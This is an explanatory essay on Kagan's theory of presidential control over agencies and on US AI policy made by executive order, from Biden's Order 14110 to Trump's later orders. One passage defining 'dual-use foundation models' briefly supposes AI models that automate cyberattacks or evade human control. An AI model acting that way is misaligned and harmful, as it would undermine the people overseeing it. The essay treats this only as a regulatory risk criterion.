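# Kagan's theory of presidential administration and US AI policy by executive order

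## What did Kagan argue about the President's power over agencies?

Presidential administration is government in which the President steers the regulatory work of federal agencies and presents it to the public as his own. The term comes from Elena Kagan's *Presidential Administration*, a 2001 article in the Harvard Law Review. Kagan, now a Supreme Court justice, was then a visiting professor who had recently left her job as deputy director of the Domestic Policy Council in Bill Clinton's White House. She argued that a President may usually tell the heads of executive agencies how to use the powers Congress has given them, and that government is more accountable and more effective when he does. She did not write about artificial intelligence, but Presidents have made much of US federal AI policy this way. Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it in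 January 2025 and then issued his own.

Some background explains why her claim was controversial. Congress writes federal statutes but delegates much of the detail, which means that it gives someone else, usually a named official such as the Secretary of Labor, the power to make rules or decisions on a subject. To make a binding rule, the official's agency normally has to publish a draft, take public comments and then issue a final text. A successor who wants to repeal a rule made through this notice-and-comment process normally has to go through it again. An executive order, which is a signed, published instruction from the President to the executive branch, is quicker, and a later President can revoke it with another order.

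The President has more control over some agencies than others. He can dismiss the head of an executive agency, such as the Department of Commerce, for any reason. Congress has tried to protect the heads of independent agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), from dismissal without a good reason.

Congress mostly gives power to the official and does not mention the President. Can he then tell the official what to decide?

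### How Clinton directed the agencies

On May 23, 1999, in a commencement address at Grambling State University in Louisiana, Clinton announced that he was directing the Secretary of Labor to issue a rule letting states use their unemployment insurance systems to pay new parents who stayed at home. The written memorandum gave the Secretary slightly more discretion than the speech did. About six months later, Clinton appeared with the Secretary to unveil the proposed rule and spoke of it as almost settled, although the public comment period had not yet begun. After another six months and a White House review of the draft, he announced the final rule in his weekly radio address. Congress had given the rulemaking power to the Secretary, whose department issued the rule, but Clinton had ordered it and presented it as his own at every stage.

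Kagan saw three techniques at work in episodes like this. Clinton inherited the first, regulatory review. In 1981 Ronald Reagan ordered executive agencies to send their major draft rules, with an analysis of costs and benefits, to the White House budget office (OMB) before publishing them. OMB sent back, or agencies withdrew, about 85 rules a year. These were under four percent of the total but tended to include the important ones. Reagan's lawyers still disclaimed any right to overrule an agency head. Clinton's Executive Order 12866 of 1993 went further by having the President settle disputes between OMB and an agency, "to the extent permitted by law". Hardly anybody used the procedure. Sally Katzen, who ran the reviews from 1993 to 1998, could recall one dispute that reached Clinton that way. But Kagan was interested in the order's implied claim that a decision Congress had assigned to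 a Secretary ultimately belonged to the President.

Clinton acted on that claim through directives, which were published memoranda telling agency heads to propose a rule or take some other step. Kagan went through the presidential papers and counted the written directives on regulatory policy:

| President | Years in office | Directives on regulatory policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reagan | 8 | 9 |
| George H. W. Bush | 4 | 4 |
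| Clinton | 8 | 107 |

Reagan used none of his nine directives to tell an agency to start or finish making a rule. Clinton issued five, four and six directives in his first three years, then between 17 and 20 in every year after that. Kagan attributed the increase mainly to the return of divided government, because a President who cannot get his bills through a hostile Congress looks for things he can order agencies to do.

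Kagan's count left out unpublished instructions and any directive that concerned only federal staff, land or operations, and she allowed that another researcher might classify a few differently. The gap of 107 to 13 is large enough to remain even if many were reclassified. It is harder to know whether the memoranda changed what agencies did or only put the President's name on it. On this question, Kagan relied on her own recollections and on interviews with former White House and agency officials. They told her that ideas came from both the White House and the agencies, and that White House staff almost always drafted the memoranda and then checked whether agencies had complied. The officials were describing their own work, but those from the agencies described the process much as those from the White House did, which makes their accounts somewhat more credible.

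Kagan calls the remaining technique "appropriation", by which she means the President publicly presenting an agency's work as his own. Clinton personally announced rules, grants, reports and even lawsuits that earlier Presidents would have left to a cabinet secretary. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed limits on marketing tobacco to minors in 1995, he told reporters that he was imposing them "by executive authority". The agency's 921-page final rule and annex did not mention him.

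Kagan thought a President gained influence over an agency by publicly claiming its actions as his own. Once he has promised an outcome in public, the agency will find it awkward to reach a different one, and his staff have a reason to get involved early so that he will have something to announce. But claiming an action could not expand the agency's legal power. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down the FDA's tobacco rule, by five votes to four, because the agency had gone beyond its statute.

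### Three kinds of presidential instruction

Presidents had issued important orders long before Clinton, including Harry Truman's order desegregating the armed forces. But Kagan observed that, outside foreign policy, most of the older orders concerned public land, the federal workforce or the government's other operations, and the President usually claimed that a statute or the Constitution gave him the power. Clinton's directives involved power that Congress had given to someone else. Splitting the older orders into two groups, with Clinton's directives as a third, gives a classification that is useful for reading any modern order, including those on AI.

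Sometimes the President uses powers that Congress has given to him directly. Clinton, for example, put vast tracts of public land off limits to development by declaring them national monuments. A court reviewing such an order has to decide whether the President stayed within the statute, but it doesn't need to ask whose decision it was.

Sometimes the President is managing the government's own staff, purchasing and operations. Clinton told agencies to hire set numbers of welfare recipients and tried to keep federal contracts from companies that used child labor. Orders like these can put strong pressure on private firms, because firms want the contracts. They can also fail in court. A federal appeals court struck down Clinton's order against contractors that permanently replaced striking workers, ruling that it conflicted with national labor law.

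Sometimes the President instructs an agency head on how to use discretion that Congress delegated to that agency head, as in the paid-leave memorandum. Kagan calls this claimed power directive authority, and the President needs her theory only for instructions of this kind. Many of these instructions are lawful even without it. The Constitution lets the President require written opinions from the heads of departments, so he can order a report, and most administrative lawyers accept that he may also consult officials and press his views on them. His authority is disputed when he dictates the result.

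A long executive order often contains all three kinds of instruction, so it makes more sense to classify each clause than to label the whole order as one kind.

### The legal argument

The constitutional case against Clinton's directives begins with *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court stopped Truman from seizing steel mills. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the President is not a lawmaker, so Truman needed authority from Congress and did not have it. Clinton could cite many statutes, but in them Congress had given the discretion to secretaries and administrators. Most administrative lawyers concluded that a President could question such an official, argue with her and ultimately fire her, but could not make the decision for her. Kagan noted that no court had ruled on the point.

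Kagan agreed that Congress may shield officials from the President's control. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court had allowed Congress to stop a President from firing an FTC commissioner without cause. She reasoned that if Congress can do that, it can also impose a milder limit, letting the President fire an official but not give that official orders.

Kagan denied that Congress gives a decision to the Secretary alone every time it writes "the Secretary shall". Congress ordinarily names an official without specifying whether the President may direct that official's decision. The wording could mean that the Secretary alone decides, or that the Secretary, rather than another official, decides under the President's direction. Since both readings fit, courts need a presumption, a default that applies unless Congress writes otherwise.

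For executive agencies, Kagan chose the default that leaves the President in control. Congress knows that he nominates these officials, can fire them at will and can demand explanations from them. She thought it would be strange for Congress to leave those powers in place while silently removing his power to give orders. She compared such delegations to military regulations that give the captain of a Navy ship broad authority over how the ship operates. Most people would read the regulations as excluding the captain's peers and subordinates, not as preventing the captain's own commander from giving instructions. She read a delegation to the Secretary of Commerce the same way, as excluding the Secretary of Labor but not the President.

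She argued for the opposite default for independent agencies. Congress limited the President's power to appoint and remove commissioners because it wanted to keep him out of their decisions, so courts should read a delegation of power to a commission as excluding him.

Kagan thought it likely that Congress usually has no intention about presidential control, and she did not claim that her reading recovers one. In that case, she wrote, one should choose the default that makes for better government, and she defended presidential control as more accountable and more effective. Her legal argument therefore relies on a policy argument, and someone who rejects the policy argument has much less reason to accept the legal one.

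Kagan's presumption also gives the President no more power than the official had. The President cannot override Congress's orders to the official, and a rule that requires public comment still requires it when the President wants the rule. Clinton respected these limits, at least in form. He directed agencies to propose rules and never formally ordered a final rule before the comment period had ended.

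Kagan's theory differs from unitary executive theory, the view that the Constitution itself gives the President full control of everyone who executes federal law. The two lead to the same result for an ordinary delegation to the Commerce Department, but not when Congress restricts the President's control. If a law told the Secretary of Commerce to set a standard and forbade the President to direct the choice, Kagan would have enforced the prohibition, while a believer in the unitary executive would call it unconstitutional. She found the original meaning of the Constitution's article on the presidency too imprecise to support the unitary theory, and she did not want to take the whole question away from elected legislators. She added that the precedents protecting independent agencies were "almost certain to remain the law", and they lasted another 25 years.

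### Objections

Peter Strauss, an administrative law scholar at Columbia, had argued since 1984 that agencies, not the President, hold what he called "ultimate decisional authority". *Overseer, or "The Decider"?* (2007) argues that the President is an overseer. In his view, a President may ask questions, coordinate and argue, and officials will usually go along out of loyalty or political sense. But Strauss thought an official who believes she owes the President respect is in a different position from one who believes the law compels her to obey, and he wanted officials to know that the decision and the responsibility for it were theirs.

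Kagan's article argues that the line between commanding an official and influencing one is so fine that we should not assume Congress meant to draw it. But elsewhere in the article she insists on the same line. In her account, Clinton went beyond influencing agencies to commanding them, and this mattered because a public command can move an agency when quiet pressure cannot. She borrows Strauss's phrase "psychology of government" to explain the effect. If command works so differently from influence, Congress might well have cared about the difference. She could still answer that Congress can care about the difference without legislating on it.

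Kevin Stack made a more technical objection in *The President's Statutory Powers to Administer the Laws* (2006). Congress sometimes gives a power to the President by name, so Stack argued that when it names only an official, we should infer that it meant to leave the President out. Kagan had anticipated this kind of argument. She wrote that naming the President still has a purpose on her reading, because it lets him choose which official will do the work, whereas naming the Secretary of Labor takes that choice away. She also distrusted the general rule that mentioning one thing excludes another, and quoted Judge Richard Posner's remark that "Not every silence is pregnant."

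But Kagan conceded that the argument against her would succeed if Congress sometimes delegated power to an official and stipulated that the President had ultimate control. She wrote that she knew of no such statute. Stack bases his case on a long practice that comes very close, in which Congress grants power to an officer on the express condition that the President approves or directs its use. If Congress gives the President a role expressly in some statutes, its failure to do so in others begins to look deliberate. In Kagan's defense, many different Congresses wrote these laws, with no common drafting manual, but this is still the strongest objection to her argument on its own terms.

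In *The Making of Presidential Administration* (2024), Ashraf Ahmed, Lev Menand and Noah Rosenblum challenge the history behind Kagan's argument, treating presidential control of agency policy as a recent and contested political achievement rather than a settled feature of American government. A surprising amount of Kagan's own evidence supports them. She cites an American Bar Association report from just before Reagan took office, which found that Presidents had generally avoided intervening directly in rulemaking. She also describes a 1975 proposal by Lloyd Cutler, later counsel to Jimmy Carter, for a statute that would let the President direct agencies on particular regulatory issues. Cutler evidently thought the President needed such a statute, but Clinton later did much the same thing without one.

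This history weakens the Navy analogy, which works only if everyone already understands that the captain takes orders from a superior. A Congress that delegated power to an agency head in 1935 or 1970 may not have thought of the President as that superior. Kagan could reply that the opposite view wasn't firmly established either, since nineteenth-century attorneys general disagreed about whether Presidents had directive authority. Congress's intent would then remain an open question, as she expected, and she would rely on her policy argument to settle it.

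### *Trump v. Slaughter*

In March 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC, telling her that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He did not accuse her of inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance, the only grounds the statute allowed. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for him 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that FTC commissioners make binding rules, decide cases and sue companies, that all of this is executive power, and that the President must be able to remove the people who exercise it. The Court overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

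Kagan joined Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent from the final decision and wrote no opinion herself. She had written her own dissent in September 2025, when the Court allowed the firing to take effect while the case went on. Good Morning America (2025) quoted her as writing that the President could not fire a commissioner "without any reason", and that ruling otherwise meant reversing *Humphrey's Executor*. Her dissent was consistent with her 2001 article, at least on this point. She had argued there for presidential control, but she had also accepted that Congress may create independent agencies and said that Presidents should stay out of their decisions.

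Roberts, writing for the majority, quoted the article anyway, for her observation that an agency insulated from the President tends to come under Congress's influence instead. Justice Neil Gorsuch cited her in a concurrence for the point that the ideal of neutral expert administration had come to look quaint. Neither relied on her presumption about delegations.

Kagan's distinction between executive and independent agencies has largely disappeared for removal, at least where an agency regulates as the FTC does. The U.S. Supreme Court left open whether this extends to the Federal Reserve and bodies such as the Tax Court. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, it dealt with the attempted removal of a Federal Reserve governor, who stays in the job for now, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*.

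The President's power to direct independent agencies is less certain than his power to remove their commissioners. Roberts wrote about firing commissioners, and the Court did not have to decide whether a President may dictate how they vote. Kagan's reasoning could support either side. She read delegations to independent agencies as excluding the President because Congress had wanted those agencies to be independent, and the Court's 2026 decision does not change what Congress wanted in 1914. But she also relied on commissioners not being the President's subordinates in other respects, and now they are. Gorsuch had no doubt about the practical result. He wrote that the President now directly controls both independent and executive agencies. Trump had already extended regulatory review to many independent agencies through Executive Order 14215 in 2025.

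The ruling also weakens Kagan's opening concession that Congress may free officials from presidential commands. She inferred this largely from Congress's power to protect officials against removal, and for agencies like the FTC that power no longer exists. Her only other support was a sentence in *Myers v. United States* (1926), in which the Supreme Court allowed that some duties may be "so peculiarly and specifically committed" to one officer that the President might not be able to overrule that officer. Roberts relied more heavily on *Myers* than on any other precedent, so the sentence may still matter. Even so, the law has moved a long way toward the unitary theory that Kagan rejected.

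Gorsuch's concurrence in *Slaughter* raised a further problem, which affects executive agencies too. Kagan offered her presumption as a default that Congress could change with a clear sentence in a statute, but a President who values his authority has every reason to veto a bill that reduces it. Gorsuch wrote that Congress can give power away by a simple majority but may need enough votes to override a veto to get it back. For existing statutes, then, whichever default the courts adopt is likely to remain in place.

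## What did Biden's 2023 AI order do, and what survived its revocation?

Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), on October 30, 2023. It fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and mostly assigns tasks to named officials, with a deadline for each. The order begins with eight principles: AI should be safe and secure, and the government should promote innovation and competition, support workers, advance civil rights, protect consumers, protect privacy, manage its own use of AI well and lead other countries in governing the technology.

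Biden told departments to apply the principles, which imposed no duties on companies. The Commerce Department would write guidelines for testing AI models, and the Energy Department would build tools to check whether models could help someone make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The departments of Labor, Education, Transportation and others had assignments in their own fields. A new White House AI Council, with a chair and 28 other named officials, would coordinate the departments. The deadlines ran from 30 to 540 days. The last, for setting up four new AI research institutes, fell on April 22, 2025, three months after Biden's term ended.

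### Which powers Biden used

The clause that put the most pressure on private companies relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute for preparing American industry to support the national defense. According to the Commerce Department in the Federal Register (2024), the Act lets the President require reports from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Congress gave this power directly to the President, so Biden did not need Kagan's theory to use it. Barack Obama had already delegated it to the department in Executive Order 13603 of 2012.

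Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports on "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose AI models that could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control. Their developers had to report:

- their training plans and security precautions
- who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) and how they protected them
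- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities

Until the Secretary chose other criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster of that size running at its theoretical peak would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

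Biden also used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a President regulate some transactions with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. Under that Act, he directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreigners who trained large models on their machines.

Other clauses covered the government's own use of AI. OMB had 150 days to issue guidance to agencies, and each agency would appoint a chief AI officer. OMB would also set minimum safeguards for AI that affected people's rights or safety, such as checking data quality, telling people when an agency was using AI and letting them appeal to a human.

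The rest of the order mostly concerned powers that Congress had given to department heads, which is where Kagan's argument could matter. But Biden usually didn't dictate a result. For instance, he told the Secretary of State to "consider initiating a rulemaking" on exchange visas. Even Peter Strauss, who thinks the President may only oversee such decisions, could accept an instruction like that.

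A few clauses were closer to Clinton's directives. Biden told the Secretary of Housing and Urban Development to issue guidance on how tenant-screening software might violate the Fair Housing Act. He also told agencies that fund life-sciences research to require grant recipients to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed a new screening framework. The order's last section preserves "the authority granted by law" to each agency head, standard language that also appears in Trump's orders. That language doesn't settle who prevails if the President and a Secretary disagree.

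Biden excluded independent agencies from the order's definition of "agency" and "encouraged" them to help rather than commanding them. In the clause on tenant screening, he ordered the Secretary of Housing to issue guidance but, in the same sentence, only encouraged the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to do so. This fits the default that Kagan proposed for independent agencies. With the Bureau, he was more cautious than the law on removal required, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 2020 that the President could fire its director at will.

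### What a revocation ends

A later President can revoke an executive order with a signature, without a vote, public consultation or stated reason. Companies and citizens who liked the old order can rarely challenge the revocation in court. Biden's order, like most, stated that it gave no one enforceable rights.

What officials produced under the order may have its own legal basis. A final notice-and-comment rule gets its force from a statute, which only Congress can repeal. To repeal the rule, an agency has to go through a new rulemaking. It also has to give adequate reasons, as the Supreme Court held in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), after regulators dropped a car-safety requirement without a good explanation. A contract continues on its own terms. Biden had the Defense Department hire the National Academies to study AI and biosecurity, and the Academies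 published their report in 2025, after the revocation.

The effect of revocation varies more for institutions. An office inside a department usually relies on the department's own powers and budget, so it continues until someone closes it. But the White House AI Council existed only because Biden's order created it, so it lost its legal basis when the order was revoked.

Even if a rule survives legally, an agency can stop enforcing it. Commerce did this with its January 2025 rule on exporting advanced AI chips, which was not a product of Order 14110. According to GAO, Congress's audit office, the rule took effect on January 13, 2025, and companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it. Two days before that deadline, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. Freifeld (2026), in *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*, reported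 that the department had withdrawn its draft replacement in March 2026 without giving a reason.

### The orders of January 2025

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office, after it had been in force for 448 days. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), also known as Executive Order 14148, lists 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, with the AI order well down the list at item (ggg). Its opening section criticizes diversity programs, open borders and "climate extremism" but does not mention AI. The revocation was still deliberate, since the 2024 Republican platform had called the AI order dangerous and promised to repeal it.

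Trump also told two of his White House policy directors to review all agency actions under the 78 items. Three days later he ordered a separate review for AI in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). His advisers on science, AI and national security were to identify any actions under Biden's order that might hinder American "global AI dominance". Agency heads were then to "suspend, revise, or rescind" those actions, or propose to do so, where the law allowed. Until these changes were final, they were to grant every exemption the existing rules permitted.

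Trump had already revoked Biden's order when he signed Order 14179, although people often describe the later order as the one that did so. Its first section states that it "revokes certain existing AI policies", but none of its clauses revokes anything. The work that officials had done in response to Biden's instructions remained, and Trump could not undo all of it just by signing an order, so he needed a review.

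The emergency powers also outlasted the order. In March Trump wrote to the Speaker of the House to report the revocation, citing the emergency statutes. He added that the national emergency over malicious cyber activity, which Obama declared in 2015, remained in effect. Biden had relied on that emergency for the order's clauses on cloud companies, so Trump still had the power to impose similar requirements.

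### The reporting requirement

On January 26, 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning the largest models. It proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register on September 11. Each quarter, companies would notify the bureau of any training run above 10²⁶ operations that they planned for the next six months. The bureau would then send them detailed questions, which they would have 30 days to answer.

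The bureau kept Biden's main threshold but changed his definition of a large computing cluster, dropping the condition that the machines sit in one data center and raising the minimum speed of the connections between them from 100 to 300 gigabits a second. It expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies and to take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. The lower end of that range was realistic at the time because the bureau believed all or nearly all models in use were below the threshold.

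The bureau had to justify using the Defense Production Act for this. It reasoned that makers of aircraft, satellites and security software would increasingly build AI models into their products, so the government needed to know whether American models were available, reliable and secure. That is a fairly ordinary reason to survey an industry, but it is less obvious that a law about industrial capacity covers questions about whether a model could help terrorists make biological weapons. The bureau answered that the defense industry had to prepare for enemies who used such models. No court ruled on the point before Trump revoked the order.

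Public comments closed on October 11, 2024, and the bureau did not issue a final rule in the 101 days before Trump took office. The proposal was not binding, so the new administration could abandon it. If the bureau had finished in time, Trump could not have removed the rule with a signature alone, although Congress could have used a special procedure to overturn a rule issued that late.

The legal power to require reports survived, however. The bureau had cited the Defense Production Act, Obama's 2012 order and Biden's order as authority for its proposal, and Trump revoked only Biden's order. A President can therefore demand similar reports again without a new statute, as long as Congress keeps renewing the Act.

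### Rules for the government's own use of AI

In March 2024, OMB issued the guidance that Biden had asked for as Memorandum M-24-10. Trump did not revoke it directly, but in Order 14179 he gave OMB 60 days to revise it, along with a companion memorandum on buying AI, to fit his own policy.

Memorandum M-25-21, which replaced M-24-10 in April 2025, kept much of its structure. Agencies still needed chief AI officers, and the larger ones still needed AI governance boards. M-24-10 had set separate safeguards for AI that affected rights and AI that affected safety. OMB merged the two categories into one, "high-impact" AI, and still required testing before use, impact assessments, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. It removed most of the specific requirements on discrimination and put more emphasis on adopting AI quickly.

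One reason for the continuity is that Congress had already required OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI. Another is that some of the policy came from Trump, who signed Executive Order 13960 on trustworthy AI in government in December 2020. Biden later assigned the new chief AI officers responsibilities from that order.

The annual lists of how agencies use AI show the effect of a statute most clearly. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) based the duty to report on Biden's order, the memorandum M-24-10, and the Advancing American AI Act, which Congress passed in 2022. Within nine months the order and the memorandum were no longer in effect, but the statute remained in force. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) continued the lists. It let agencies report common commercial software in bulk, because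 listing every use had become impractical, but warned that they could not leave those uses out entirely, given their "statutory obligations".

The statute required some reporting to continue but let OMB decide how much detail to ask for, so the duty could become less demanding under a new President.

### The AI Safety Institute

Biden's order directed the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to write guidelines for developing AI safely and for red-team testing, and to start work on ways of evaluating dangerous capabilities. NIST is a long-established agency that develops measurements and technical standards. The order doesn't mention an AI Safety Institute, but two days after Biden signed it, his administration announced that it would set one up inside NIST to do much of this work. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with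 OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their new models for testing.

Revoking the order did not close the institute, because it was part of NIST. But Congress had not written it into law, so the Commerce Secretary could reshape it as he liked. In June 2025 Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. When he announced the change, he complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

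The center's new name omitted "safety", but much of its work continued. Lutnick told it to make voluntary agreements with AI developers and to evaluate models for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. He also told it to assess foreign AI systems and to resist what he considered burdensome foreign regulation of American companies. No statute protected the testing function, so it survived only because the new administration found a use for it.

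### The data center order

Biden signed another AI order, Executive Order 14141, on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office. *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (White House, 2025) directed the Defense and Energy departments each to look for at least three sites on federal land by February 28. The departments could then lease the sites to companies, which would build data centers large enough to train the most advanced models and have the centers running by the end of 2027. The companies had to match the centers' electricity demand with new clean power, pay for the infrastructure themselves and meet high labor standards.

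An order signed so late in a presidency depends almost entirely on the next President to carry it out. Trump did not include it among the orders he revoked on his first day, though he did include one that Biden had signed two days after it. He revoked it on July 23, 2025, with a single sentence in Executive Order 14318, the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The order had been in force for 190 days, all but six of them under Trump.

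The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) cited "pages of DEI and climate requirements" as the reason (DEI means diversity, equity and inclusion). Trump kept Biden's central idea of putting data centers on federal land and told the Interior, Energy and Defense departments to make sites available. He dropped the clean-power condition, and his definition of supporting infrastructure included gas turbines and coal equipment. Both presidents relied on existing federal land statutes, so Trump could discard Biden's conditions without going to Congress.

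### Was the revocation typical?

In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017), Vanderbilt University political scientist Sharece Thrower studied how long executive orders last. She applied survival analysis to orders from 1937 to 2013 to estimate how the risk of revocation changes with an order's characteristics and the politics of the time. The method can also use data from orders that are still in force. Thrower found that an order is more likely to be revoked when the sitting President is ideologically far from the one who signed it. Based on that finding, Biden's AI order was at high risk as soon as Trump won the election.

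But most of Biden's orders survived Trump's first day. Of the 78 items that Trump revoked, 67 were executive orders and 11 were memoranda. Comparing his list with the numbering of Biden's orders gives the following picture:

| Year Biden signed the order | Orders signed | Revoked on January 20, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 77 | 45 |
| 2022 | 29 | 8 |
| 2023 | 24 | 5 |
| 2024 | 19 | 2 |
| January 2025 | 13 | 7 |
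| Total | 162 | 67 |

Trump revoked about two in five of Biden's executive orders, but only one in five of those from 2023. Besides the AI order, he revoked four from that year, which dealt with racial equity, White House review of regulations, environmental justice and the end of Covid vaccination requirements for federal workers. He mostly chose subjects on which the parties disagreed, and by 2025 AI safety had become one of them.

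The table covers one day in one change of government, so it can't give a general rate. Some of Biden's orders had already lapsed or concerned routine matters such as federal pay, so two in five is a low estimate for politically contested orders. Trump also revoked another batch in March 2025, through the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), and the data center order in July.

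Biden's AI order relied on several earlier orders that lasted much longer than it did, including Obama's 2012 order on the Defense Production Act and his 2015 cyber emergency. Biden had also built on Trump's 2020 order instead of revoking it. These earlier orders gave officials powers or procedures that Presidents of both parties found useful. Biden's order combined such powers and procedures with commitments on civil rights, labor and safety that Trump had campaigned against. Its quick revocation and the survival of the parts Trump could use were therefore both fairly typical for a prominent order on a subject that divides the parties.

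## How have Trump's orders directed AI policy, and will they last longer?

Biden put most of his AI policy into one long order. Trump revoked it and has since made his own policy in a series of shorter orders on separate subjects. The administration's AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, lists orders on everything from childhood cancer research to state AI laws. Apart from the July 2025 order on data center permits, these are the main ones:

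| Signed | Subject | What Trump told officials to do | Power involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 23, 2025 | Ideological bias | Buy only language models that meet two principles | Control of federal purchasing |
| July 23, 2025 | AI exports | Promote packages of American AI products abroad | Existing export and finance programs |
| November 24, 2025 | Genesis Mission | Build a shared AI platform for scientific research | Control of federal laboratories and data |
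| December 11, 2025 | State AI laws | Sue states, restrict their grants and issue federal policies against their laws | Litigation, and discretion that Congress delegated to agencies |
| June 2, 2026 | Advanced AI and security | Strengthen cyber defenses and design voluntary testing of new models | Existing cybersecurity powers and companies' consent |
| September 29, 2026 | Terminology | Replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" | Control of official documents |

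Trump usually cites only "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" as his authority. The White House's *Executive Order on Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* names a statute, section 301 of title 3, but that section only lets a President delegate his own functions to other officials. Readers usually have to check which official each clause instructs, and what that official can already do, to identify the power an order relies on.

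### Ideological bias in the AI that the government buys

Trump's first major attempt to influence how AI models behave was Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, of July 2025. He told agencies to buy large language models, the systems behind chatbots, only if they follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that it should not slant its answers toward what Trump called ideological dogmas, with diversity, equity and inclusion as his main example. Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

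The order works through contract terms and imposes nothing on models sold to private customers. If a vendor breaks those terms and does not fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system. OMB had 120 days to write guidance and took about three weeks longer, issuing Memorandum M-26-04 on December 11, 2025. Vendors can meet much of the guidance by providing documents about how they built and tested a model and giving users a way to report bad answers. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures.

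Trump does not need Kagan's theory here because he is managing the government's own purchasing, but he must still follow other laws, as Clinton's failed order on striking workers showed. The First Amendment also limits what he can require. The government can specify the product it wants, but in 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that it could not require groups that took its AIDS funding to adopt its views on prostitution. An AI company that sells one model to everyone may find it cheaper to change the model for all its customers, which would extend the order's effects well beyond the government. Disclosure requirements make this less likely than a strict neutrality test would.

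### The order against state AI laws

Trump used an executive order against state AI laws after Congress had declined to pass a statute against them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove from a budget bill a provision meant to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. That December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which cites Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination as an example of the state laws he opposed.

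An executive order cannot override state law by itself. The Constitution places itself, federal statutes and treaties above state law. Valid agency regulations also override state law, because Congress authorized them. A President's instruction to his own officials has no such force. George W. Bush issued a memorandum telling state courts to reconsider the cases of certain Mexican prisoners, but the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that it did not bind Texas. Trump therefore told federal officials to put pressure on the states in several ways.

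Trump gave Attorney General Pam Bondi 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force, whose sole job is to challenge state AI laws in court, and she set it up in January 2026. The Constitution gives Congress control over interstate commerce, and one of the task force's main arguments is that states interfere with that commerce when they regulate AI companies that operate nationwide. That argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's rules on how farmers raise pigs for pork sold in the state, even though most of the farms were elsewhere.

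Executive orders do not bind the public, and Tech Policy Press' *Why Trump's AI EO Will Be DOA in Court* predicted that Trump's order would probably fail partly for that reason. But the task force can base its lawsuits on the Constitution and federal statutes, and the Attorney General could have brought the same cases without an order.

Trump also used federal funding to put pressure on states. He gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to identify onerous state AI laws and set conditions on a $42 billion program for expanding broadband. States with such laws would lose access to the money left over after paying for networks, to the extent federal law allowed. He told other agencies to consider similar conditions on their grants.

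Kagan's theory matters most for this part of the order. Her presumption would let Trump direct the Secretary's choices, but only within the discretion Congress gave the Secretary. Congress created the broadband program in 2021 to connect people to the internet, and the Supreme Court requires conditions on grants to states to be clear and related to the purpose of the money. A state that lost funds over a law on hiring software, for example, would therefore have a reasonable case.

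Trump then directed the chairs of two independent agencies to act. He told the FTC chair to explain when federal consumer protection law overrides state laws that require "alterations of the truthful outputs of AI models". He told the chair of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to open a proceeding on a national disclosure standard that would replace conflicting state ones. Trump wrote that the chairs "shall" act, whereas Biden had only "encouraged" independent agencies to help with his AI order. Trump did this six months before he won *Trump v. Slaughter*. Kagan's default for independent agencies would have kept him out of both decisions.

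Even if their chairs follow the president's orders, the FTC and FCC have limited legal power to carry them out. An FTC policy statement gives the agency's reading of its own statute, and a court can disagree with it. An FCC rule could override state law, but the agency would first have to show that statutes about telephones, broadcasting and cable let it regulate AI models.

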